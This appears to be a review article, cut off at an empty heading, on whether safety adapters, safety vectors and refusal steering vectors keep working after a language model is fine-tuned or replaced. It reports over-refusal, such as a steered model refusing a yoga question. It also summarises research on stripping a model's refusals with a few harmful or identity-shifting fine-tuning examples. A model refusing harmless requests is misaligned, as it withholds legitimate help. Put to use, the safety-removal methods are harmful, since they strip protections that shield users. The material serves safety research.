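# Do bolt-on safety modules survive base model updates and transfer across model families?

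## Bolt-on safety modules and the ways a base model can change

A bolt-on safety module is a small addition that makes a language model safer without retraining all of it. Examples include LoRA adapters, which add a compact correction to some of the model's weights; safety vectors, which are full-size corrections that developers merge into the weights; and steering vectors, which shift the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing the weights. Developers fit each module to one particular model, called the base model, which may have had only its initial training on general text (pretraining) or safety training as well.

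The base model under a safety module can change when users train it further on their own data, when its developer publishes a new version, or when a company replaces it with a larger model or another developer's. In *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-trained Models*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) write that practitioners typically repeat their fine-tuning for ordinary skills when a new version is released. Safety modules face the same problem, and one that stops working after an update may also give no sign of it. A separate filter that reads only the text going into and out of a model does not depend on the model's internals, so whether it survives an update is a different question.

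### Weights, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It does this through a stack of layers, each consisting mostly of matrices, which are large grids of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same for every prompt until someone trains the model again. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular prompt, so they differ from one prompt to the next.

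In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token has a running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) follows the usual terminology in calling it the residual stream. A layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If x is the residual stream for one token at the start of a layer, the layer does two things:

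x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP processes each token separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. A module can therefore attach to the matrices or to the residual stream that runs between them.

### How each module is built

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. They freeze a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns and train a correction in the form of a product:

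W′ = W + BA

Here B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × k matrix, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix with r = 8, an unrestricted correction would contain about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 65,536. B starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter does nothing. Hu and colleagues attached their adapters only to the attention matrices. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, using rank 4 on the query and value matrices in each layer reduced the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. An operator can keep the adapter separate or add BA to W. Both options give the same outputs, and subtracting BA undoes the merge unless someone has trained the merged weights further.

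*CLEAR* (2026) is a recent safety adapter of this kind. It is trained on harmful prompts paired with safe answers and is attached to the query and value matrices of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. A small gate network reads the model's activations on the prompt and outputs a number g between 0 and 1. Each adapted matrix then computes (W + gBA)h, where W is the original weight matrix, BA is the adapter's update, and h is the input. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share that the model answered harmfully fell from 32.3% to 0.5%. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was about seven points higher than with an ordinary adapter that is always on. The gate also makes the module depend on the base model in a second way, because the gate has to suit the model's activations just as BA has to suit its weights. An update to the base model can disturb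 either match.

The idea of adding and subtracting whole sets of weights goes back to Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Write θ for all of a model's weights in one long list. A task vector is the difference that fine-tuning made:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

Anyone can add τ, the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights, to other weights θ of the same architecture, giving θ_new = θ + λτ, with the strength λ chosen on held-out data. Adding τ to the original model with λ = 1 recovers the fine-tuned model. Subtracting τ pushes the model away from what the fine-tuning taught.

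Ilharco and colleagues used this subtraction to reduce toxicity in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. They fine-tuned the model on highly toxic internet comments until 57% of its output was toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%, so the reduction depended on the direction of the change, not just its size. Their vector is an early example of what later work calls a safety vector, a task vector that captures the difference between a safer and a less safe version of a model.

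In image models, Ilharco and colleagues also found that vectors for different tasks were close to perpendicular, and speculated that this is why adding several causes little interference. Adding a safety vector to a model fine-tuned for medicine, for example, similarly relies on the two changes interfering little with each other. A LoRA adapter is a task vector in compressed form, since W′ − W = BA.

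Steering vectors work on activations. In the notation of *OPIUM* (2026), the model runs as usual up to some layer ℓ, where the operator adds a fixed vector v with strength α:

h′ = h + αv

The remaining layers then use the altered h. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), many studies have found the effect fragile and very sensitive to the chosen strength. So the module consists of v, its layer and its α, all tuned on one model.

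The steering vector that matters most for safety is the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens that follow the instruction. They then subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

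This gives one candidate for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that worked best on a small validation set. To induce refusal, they added the vector r at every token in the layer it came from. Across 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, this made the models refuse even harmless requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, one of Google's Gemma models refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

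Later authors use the term slightly differently. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, use only the last token's activations and scale the vector to length one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

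Steering and weight editing also overlap. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, point out that a constant offset like αv cannot be folded into the weight matrices, but a change that scales whatever the model already writes along a direction d can. For the matrices that write into the residual stream, the edit is W′ = W + a·ddᵀW, where d has unit length. This edit adds no computation at run time, but it can only strengthen a tendency the model already has.

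### What can happen to the base model

The changes a module may face run roughly from mild to severe.

| Change | What happens | Same matrix shapes? | Descends from the old weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream fine-tuning | A user trains the released model further on a task or domain | Yes | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | A developer trains it further on large amounts of general text | Usually | Yes, at a greater distance |
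| New release | The developer publishes a successor under the same name | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Another size | The user moves to a larger or smaller model | No | Usually not |
| Another family | The user moves to another developer's model | Rarely | Usually not |

The third row is the easiest to misjudge. A model family is all the models that one developer releases under one name, while a lineage is all the models produced by further training from the same pretrained weights. A new version number can mean either more training of the old weights or a fresh start from randomly initialized weights, and the difference is large for a module. Even the mildest change deserves attention, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's built-in safety.

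People who ask whether a module "survives an update" may mean any of three things.

- **Survival.** The module is in place when the change happens. Does it still work afterwards? Glass and colleagues test this by building a steering edit into a model's weights and then fine-tuning the model.
- **Re-attachment.** The change comes first, and somebody then puts the old module onto the changed model. *SafeGene* (2026) is a design for this case, a reusable safety adapter for models that users have already fine-tuned. It readjusts only a strength coefficient per layer for each new model.
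- **Transfer.** The module goes onto a model that it was never fitted to and that may share no ancestor with the one it came from.

An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. If a module is in the weights during fine-tuning, the training may directly weaken it. If an operator re-attaches the module afterwards, the module itself is unchanged, but the weights and activations around it are different. Success on a new model also doesn't always mean that the module transferred. If a researcher computes a new refusal direction on each model and each one works, only the method has transferred. That may be good enough for a refusal direction, since the method needs only a few hundred prompts, but it may be less practical for an adapter that takes a long training run.

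### Shapes and coordinates

The more obvious obstacle to transfer is a mismatch in shape, since two matrices can be added only if they have the same number of rows and columns. An adapter for matrices 4,096 wide cannot be added to matrices 5,120 wide, and a steering vector with 4,096 entries cannot be added to a residual stream with 5,120. These mismatches are easy to detect because the software returns an error. When models differ in depth, it is also unclear which layers correspond. *SafeGene* therefore covers only models with compatible architectures.

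Two models with matching shapes can still order their neurons differently, which is a worse problem than mismatched shapes. Suppose model A has two hidden neurons. Neuron 1 carries the input x1, neuron 2 carries the input x2, and the output weights are (1, −1), so the model computes x1 − x2. In model B, neuron 1 carries x2, neuron 2 carries x1, and the output weights are (−1, 1), so the model computes −x2 + x1. This is the same function, so no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two models.

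Suppose someone wants model A to respond more strongly to x1 and fits a patch that adds (+1, 0) to the output weights. Model A then computes 2x1 − x2, as intended. The same patch changes model B's output weights from (−1, 1) to (0, 1), so model B computes just x1. Its response to x1 is unchanged, and it now ignores x2. On the input (3, 1), both models output 2 before the patch; afterward, A outputs 5 and B outputs 3. Model B needed the patch (0, +1), but no one could tell that from the original patch or the shapes of the weights.

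A network of any size can have its neurons reordered without changing what it computes. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write the reordering of one layer's neurons as a permutation matrix P. Replacing that layer's weights W₁ with PW₁, reordering its biases in the same way, and replacing the next layer's weights W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the network's output unchanged. They count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings for a small network with three layers of 512 neurons. The ordering a training run ends up with depends only on its random seed. Neurons can also differ in scale, and features can sit in different layers, so two separately trained models are unlikely to differ only in the order of their neurons. Rinaldi and colleagues say this kind of misalignment is why task vectors often fail to transfer between separately pretrained models. Several methods try to realign the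 models' coordinates before the transfer.

A common test of whether two models share coordinates is linear mode connectivity. Draw a straight line between their weights, build the models that lie along it, and see whether they work too. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measure the barrier on that line, where E is a model's error rate and t runs from 0 to 1:

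barrier = (highest value of E(tW₁ + (1 − t)W₂)) − (average of E(W₁) and E(W₂))

Two models can be counted as connected when the barrier between them is below 2%. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that blending two models loses no performance when the barrier is zero. Models A and B fail this test badly. Halfway between them, both neurons carry the average of x1 and x2, but the output weights are (0, 0), so the blended model outputs zero for every input.

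Frankle and colleagues used the test to find out how much history two models must share. They trained copies of a network on the same data in different random orders, then measured the error along a straight line between the copies' final weights. When the copies shared only their initial random weights, just the smallest network passed. In the others, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. But the copies passed when they shared the first 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, or the first 20% for the larger ResNet-50. This suggests that a network settles early in training into a set of coordinates that its descendants keep, and it is the main reason to expect that a model's lineage will matter more to a safety module than its release name. The networks were all image classifiers, however, so the result does not establish that the same holds for language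 models. In all their experiments, Ilharco and colleagues used models fine-tuned from the same pretrained start, so they did not test models without that shared history.

However, connectivity does not prove that two models share coordinates. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, build on the finding that very wide networks from independent training runs can pass the connectivity test without any reordering, once the scale of their outputs is corrected. They attribute this to the two computations running side by side in the blended network, with each model's weights hardly responding to the other's activations. If so, there is no particular reason to expect a patch fitted to one of those models to be useful in the other.

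### Measuring whether a module still works

Most of the evidence on safety comes as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts for which a judge rates the model's answer as harmful. A lower rate is safer. The judge is usually another AI model. *ACTR* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether the answer fulfils the malicious intent of the request, while *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses Llama Guard 4, a model trained to label unsafe text.

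The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on how answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each, and a request counted as a success if any of its 100 answers did. The ASR was 100% when answers were checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, 80% and 50% under two other automated procedures, and about 42% when answers were inspected by hand. ASRs from before and after an update are therefore comparable only if the judge, the prompts and the number of attempts are the same.

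A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so ASR needs to be reported alongside over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers often measure over-refusal with XSTest, whose safe prompts superficially resemble dangerous ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful requests written in an encoded form. The model might have recognized the harm through the encoding, or it might refuse anything encoded. Only testing it on harmless requests in the same encoding can distinguish these explanations. Measuring over-refusal is essential for steering vectors, because steering with the refusal direction at full strength blocks questions about yoga.

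Transfer between models can also be measured by the recovery fraction, which is the gain from the transferred module divided by the gain from a module built for the target model. Suppose a new model has an attack success rate of 40%, a module built for it lowers that to 5%, and the old module lowers it to 12%. The recovery fraction is (40 − 12) / (40 − 5) = 0.8. A negative value means the old module raised the attack success rate. When the purpose-built module gains little, small differences in the measured rates change the fraction greatly, so it is best ignored.

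Glass and colleagues use a similar ratio for survival, which they call preservation. It divides the module's effect after fine-tuning by its effect on the same model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't need a purpose-built module for comparison. Either ratio can use any score, including accuracy in mathematics, so a high recovery of mathematical skill is not evidence that refusals also transferred.

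## How ordinary fine-tuning erodes built-in safety

A chat model refuses harmful requests because its developer trained it to, and that training shaped the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. Fine-tuning changes those weights again to make the model more likely to reproduce the answers in the user's data. Unless those answers include refusals, nothing in the new training preserves the model's tendency to refuse.

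### The 2023 experiments

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) tested two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's online service without access to the weights. The researchers collected 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

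They tried three kinds of training data. The explicitly harmful data paired harmful requests with answers that complied. The identity-shifting data contained nothing toxic, but trained the model to take on a persona that puts obedience first. The benign data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and from LLaVA-Instruct, which adds questions about images. The harmfulness rate rose in every case:

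| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning Llama 2 on ten harmful examples took only five weight updates. The benign rows matter more to someone who just wants to improve a model for a particular job. Those results come from a single pass through the data and, for Llama 2, the officially recommended settings. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. In both models, safety weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories.

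Screening the training data doesn't solve this problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors can catch openly harmful examples, but benign examples contain nothing for them to detect. Adding refusals to the training data helps somewhat. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 to 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to between 20% and 22%, compared with 31.8% without them.

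### Newer models and unstable scores

Later models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's attack success rate (ASR) on a benchmark from Qi and colleagues rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The ASR of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Their training was harsher than the training behind the 2023 results on benign data, with larger steps and five passes through the data. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training damaged much more than safety. When Guo and colleagues instead trained a LoRA adapter on the same 100 examples, the ASR was only 2.4%, but it reached 44.8% with 5,000 examples.

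The most systematic replication on recent models is from Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, a software library for measuring and repairing this kind of damage. They trained four models with LoRA for one pass on each of up to five kinds of benign data, then averaged refusal rates over seven sets of harmful prompts. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused less than before. Training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on code lowered it by 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B and by 64.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B, from 78.1% to 13.6%. Predicting the damage from the type of data alone would therefore be unwise.

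The choice of benchmark can also determine whether a fine-tuned model appears safe. Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical data, after which it refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another standard benchmark. They also fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but on adversarial prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

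A specialized model isn't always less safe than its general-purpose counterpart. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no consistent effect on the rate of safety violations (p = 0.451). Seven of the medical models had lower rates. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of domain data, because a developer may also have added safety examples or other training.

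The change is harder to measure than it appears from these figures. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, with five random seeds for each run. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that the models fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share in every case, but by varying amounts. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. When the researchers repeated the test on the same model, scores also varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama scolded the user for a hateful request in one run and wrote the hateful text in another.

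Changing only the seed produced a nine-point gap, so comparing one run with a safety module to one run without it cannot establish a benefit of that size. It is also unclear how safe these models were before fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the versions that Meta and Mistral published without instruction tuning. If they trained those versions, the starting level of safety was low.

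Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the share of requests it fulfilled fell. They suspect OpenAI added its own safety measures during or after fine-tuning. This is encouraging for customers of such a service, but it provides little evidence of how fine-tuning affects unprotected weights.

In another experiment, they kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the original answers with answers from the Llama model itself. Training on these did far less harm, with an otherwise identical procedure. So the damage seems to come mainly from teaching the model to answer in a way that is new to it, and much less from the fine-tuning procedure itself.

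### Drift of the refusal direction

In the proposed mechanism, fine-tuning on ordinary questions and helpful answers repeatedly reinforces compliance, because nearly all the answers comply. The weight updates also shift the model's activations on harmful prompts, even though the data contains none, because the same weights process them. This may change the refusal direction, which is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Later layers that used to turn this difference into a refusal would then receive a weaker or unfamiliar signal.

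Fine-tuning can sharply reduce a model's safety within a few updates, according to evidence cited in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026). The paper argues that the decline would be smooth and gradual if task updates changed the few safety-critical weights, among billions, only by chance. It also cites a finding that changing a particular 3% of the weights destroys safety, while changing a random 3% has almost no effect.

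Du and colleagues measured the movement directly. They trained LoRA adapters on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca dialogues. At several points in training they computed the refusal direction afresh in every layer and compared it with the original:

cos θ = (r₀ · r_t) / (‖r₀‖ ‖r_t‖)

Here r₀ is the refusal direction before training and r_t is the direction at time t. A cosine of 1 means the direction hasn't moved, and 0 means the two are perpendicular. The cosine fell in all three models, with the largest shift in the first pass through the data and slower drift through the rest of the ten passes. The drift tended to grow with depth in the two Llama models. In Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers but still strong in the deep ones.

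To test whether this drift matters, Du and colleagues designed a penalty called ProCon, short for projection constraint. Before training, they record how far the activation x of each answer token extends along the original refusal direction, which is the projection r₀ᵀx. During training, they penalize any change in that number:

penalty = Σ |r₀ᵀx_t − r₀ᵀx₀|, summed over layers and answer tokens

total loss = task loss + α × penalty

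If a token's projection in some layer was 3.0 at the start and is now 2.2, that layer adds 0.8 to the penalty. The activation is free to move in every other direction. The coefficient α sets how much the penalty counts against learning the task. Du and colleagues call α = 0.1 or 0.2 light and α = 1 or 2 strong. The results for average ASR, over two sets of harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, were:

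| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty, last layer only | 48.3% | 69.7% | 46.1% |
| Light penalty, all layers | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty early, then none | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |

These rates are probably too high because they count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. But harmfulness scores assigned by GPT-4o also improved with the penalty in all three models.

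With the light penalty on all layers, accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary fine-tuning. A strong penalty throughout training lowered the ASR further but gave up some of the accuracy gain that fine-tuning is meant to produce (Llama 2 had gone from 41.6% to 66.0%). The gain probably shrank because a strong penalty freezes one coordinate of every answer token in every layer, and learning the task may require that coordinate to change.

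Because most of the drift happens early, Du and colleagues also tried applying a strong penalty for the first passes only, followed by ordinary training. This kept the full task gain and gave the lowest attack success rates (ASRs) in the table, but required about four extra passes for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2. Adding 1,000 safety examples lowered the ASRs to 12.9%, 9.2% and 17.6%. On Llama 2, the same examples without the penalty lowered the ASR only to 35.3%, so the penalty also contributed to the reduction.

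### Changes in the refusal region

A single direction may be too simple a model of refusal. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) identifies a few perpendicular directions in activation space, b₁ to b_k, that each contribute to refusal. It treats refusal as the region formed by all combinations of these directions with non-negative coefficients. In the paper's most fully described training run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's own weights stayed frozen and training learned only small edits to its activations. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 7% to 41%.

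The activations of harmful prompts moved away from the region. The cosine between an activation and its projection onto the original refusal directions fell from 0.91 to 0.63, and the projection shrank by about a third.

The region itself rotated. Asif and Amiri recomputed the refusal directions after training and measured their distance from the old ones as

drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀB_t‖∗

where the columns of B₀ and B_t are the old and new directions. The last term works out as the average cosine of the angles between the two sets, so with a single direction this is one minus the absolute value of Du and colleagues' cosine. Drift rose from 0 to 0.31, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.69.

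After training, the region also relied more heavily on one refusal direction. Before training, harmful prompts activated four refusal directions almost equally, with average values between 0.24 and 0.26. Afterwards the values were 0.46, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14. A refusal that depends mostly on one direction should be easier to disrupt. Asif and Amiri interpret this concentration as brittleness, but they did not measure brittleness directly here.

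The fraction of each training update to the activations that fell inside the refusal region rose from 0.12 to 0.46. A random update in this model's 4,096 dimensions would have only about √(4/4096), or 0.03, of its length inside a four-dimensional region. Activations aren't spread evenly over all those dimensions, so the fair baseline is probably higher. Still, the gap is hard to explain if task training hits the refusal region only by chance.

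RefusalGuard is a training method that penalizes the part of each learned edit that lies inside the region. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.1 cut the final ASR from 41% to 12%, while the score on useful tasks fell from 78.1% to 77.2%. At 0.5, the ASR was 7% and the task score 74.9%. The method also helped with benign data. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on school mathematics, medical questions or general instructions with an ordinary LoRA adapter, its ASRs on three benchmarks ranged from 33% to 39.5%. With RefusalGuard they ranged from 3.5% to 5.5%, and accuracy on the new task was about two points lower. This second comparison also changes the type of training, so the first is better evidence for the penalty's effect.

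### Whether drift causes the loss

The penalties are the best evidence that drift is a cause. Holding the projections in place lowered the ASR in all three of Du and colleagues' models, which should not have happened if drift were a harmless side effect. In RefusalGuard, the ASR fell further with each increase in the penalty.

Another possible explanation is that a penalty on activations restrains training in general, since gentler training is known to do less damage. But task accuracy was nearly unchanged, so the models still learned what they were supposed to, which is evidence against this explanation. A stronger test would apply the same penalty along a random direction, but Du and colleagues don't report one. Neither paper's safety measures include over-refusal, so some of the improvement could also come from models that refuse too readily.

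Even if drift is a cause, it doesn't account for the whole loss. The light penalty lowered Llama 3's ASR only from 71.3% to 62.7%. Drift can also occur without a loss of refusals, at least on a small test. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) fine-tuned three guard models, which are separate models that check text for harm, on benign Alpaca data. On 20 harmful prompts, refusals fell from 85% to 0% in one guard and from 35% to 5% in another. In the third, they rose from 5% to 15%, although its internal representations had drifted almost as far as those of the guard that fell to 0%. That rise is only two more refusals, so it supports little beyond caution about inferring safety from a drift measurement.

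Guo and colleagues argue instead that the refusal signal survives fine-tuning but a stronger compliance signal outweighs it. They applied the model's final output matrix to the residual stream after each layer to score possible next words at that point. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and went higher.

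They then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. But almost nothing happens after the final layer except the conversion into word scores, so copying its activation would restore the margin wherever the damage was. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the later layers were undoing the repair. However, Du and colleagues found that a penalty on the last layer alone protected their models much less than a penalty on all layers, which complicates this interpretation.

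The ease of repair supports the idea that the refusal signal survives fine-tuning. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Ten examples probably could not rebuild a general ability to recognize harm if training had erased it. The original model's refusal direction also still works on fine-tuned models whose own direction has drifted. Drift looks like a contributing cause that weakens the refusal signal, while the training also strengthens the tendency to comply. Seth and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether safety occupies a small, separable part of the weights, so a penalty that protects a few directions may leave some of the model's safety unprotected.

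### Why merged modules face the same pressure

Suppose an operator merges a safety adapter into a weight matrix, giving W + BA, and a user then fine-tunes the model. The training sees a single matrix of numbers and has no record of which part came from the adapter. It produces

W + BA + Δ

where Δ is whatever change lowers the loss on the user's data. The adapter's contribution BA is still there in the arithmetic. But Δ can oppose its effect, or change the activations so that compliance wins anyway. A merged safety vector or a steering edit built into the weights is in the same position.

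In the experiment closest to testing a bolt-on module, Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training before the benign fine-tuning. They trained the whole model rather than a separate module, but this also added safety through the weights. The ASR started at 0% whether they used 256 or about 10,000 examples of refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, it was 85.7% with the smaller set and 59.6% with the larger, compared with 75.4% without the extra training. So the smaller set gave no protection, and a 0% ASR before fine-tuning did not mean the safety would last.

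An operator can avoid the direct pressure of fine-tuning on the module by keeping it separate and attaching it only after the user has finished training. Freezing the module but leaving it switched on during training protects it less reliably, because the other weights can learn to work around it. The operator can also repair the model afterwards, for instance by adding a safety vector. A few examples easily restored refusals, which suggests that this can work.

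## RESTA: adding a safety vector to a fine-tuned model

RESTA (Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic) repairs a fine-tuned model by adding a stored safety vector to its weights, without training it again. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduced the method, which was the first clear test of whether safety is a weight change that fine-tuning removes and addition can restore.

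### The derivation

Call the weights of a safety-trained chat model θ⁺. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat the change that fine-tuning makes to them as the sum of two parts:

θ_tuned = θ⁺ + δ_task − λδ_safe

Here δ_task is the shift the user wanted, δ_safe is the safety vector, and λ is a positive number for how far the training pushed the model against that vector. Adding the vector back with strength γ gives

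θ_repaired = θ⁺ + δ_task − (λ − γ)δ_safe

When γ equals λ the last term disappears, leaving the original model plus the new skill.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The first controls skill at the user's task and the second controls how readily the model refuses harmful requests. The original model is (2, 5), the wanted shift is (3, 0), the safety vector is (0, 4) and λ is 0.5. Fine-tuning therefore produces (2, 5) + (3, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 4) = (5, 3).

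| Strength γ | Repaired model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (too low) | (5, 4) | Half of the lost safety returns |
| 0.5 (right) | (5, 5) | Safety is back at its original level |
| 1 (too high) | (5, 7) | The model refuses more than the original did, perhaps including harmless requests |

Nobody can read λ off a real model, so an operator has to choose γ by trial. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 0.5 throughout.

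Any change to the weights can be written as some multiple of δ_safe plus a remainder, so the algebra alone proves little. The assumption that needs testing is that the multiple of δ_safe accounts for the lost refusals and the remainder for the new skill.

### Obtaining the vector, and DARE

Bhardwaj and colleagues made an unsafe copy of the chat model by briefly training it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. The safety vector is the chat model's weights minus the unsafe copy's. This relies on the brief training having removed the refusals and little else. Subtracting the pretrained model's weights instead would mix safety with helpfulness, because chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions. The researchers made one vector for LoRA and another for full fine-tuning, and used each for every task.

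Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried DARE (drop and rescale), a technique from earlier work on merging models. It sets each entry of the fine-tuning change to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. At p = 0.3, the setting they used, about 30% of the entries become zero and the rest grow by 43%. They hoped the safety vector would work better with fewer entries opposing it. But the rescaling keeps the average change the same, including the average push against safety, and they acknowledge that this may cancel the benefit.

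### What RESTA restored

The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat. Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA and, separately, by updating all its weights, on five kinds of data: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, programming, and grade-school mathematics. GPT-4 judged the answers to harmful questions. Their main test, CatQA, has 550 questions in 11 categories. The shares of harmful answers, averaged over the five kinds of data, were:

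| Test | Original model | LoRA fine-tuning | After RESTA | Full fine-tuning | After RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 18.2% | 5.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% |

HarmfulQA is a fairer test than CatQA, which supplied the 100 questions used to build the safety vector. On HarmfulQA, RESTA removed about three-quarters of the harm added by LoRA fine-tuning and essentially all of the harm added by full fine-tuning, so the vector's effect extends beyond the questions used to build it.

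The repair was weaker in other languages. Bhardwaj and colleagues translated CatQA into Vietnamese and Chinese and tested the LoRA models trained on Chinese and English instructions. In Vietnamese, RESTA reduced harmful answers from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original model. In Chinese, it reduced them from 55.1% to 37.8%, compared with 15.3% for the original.

Adding DARE to RESTA helped little. On CatQA, it lowered the rate from 13.2% to 12.2% for LoRA and from 4.7% to 4.3% for full fine-tuning. On HarmfulQA, the fully fine-tuned models did slightly worse with DARE (2.2% rather than 1.5%).

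Adding the safety vector also reduced performance on the new tasks only slightly. Without DARE, task scores fell by an average of 2.4% of their value after LoRA fine-tuning and 0.5% after full fine-tuning. The largest loss was in programming, from 15.9% to 14.6% of problems solved, a difference of two problems on a test of 164. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ for the Chinese model, task performance stayed close to its fine-tuned level up to γ = 1, by which point safety had reached the original model's level.

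These results show that adding the vector makes a fine-tuned Llama 2 safer, but they don't show that fine-tuning had moved the weights in the opposite direction, because a push towards refusal could lower the rate of harmful responses whatever caused it to rise. Bhardwaj and colleagues also report no over-refusal test.

### Whether safety and skill are separable

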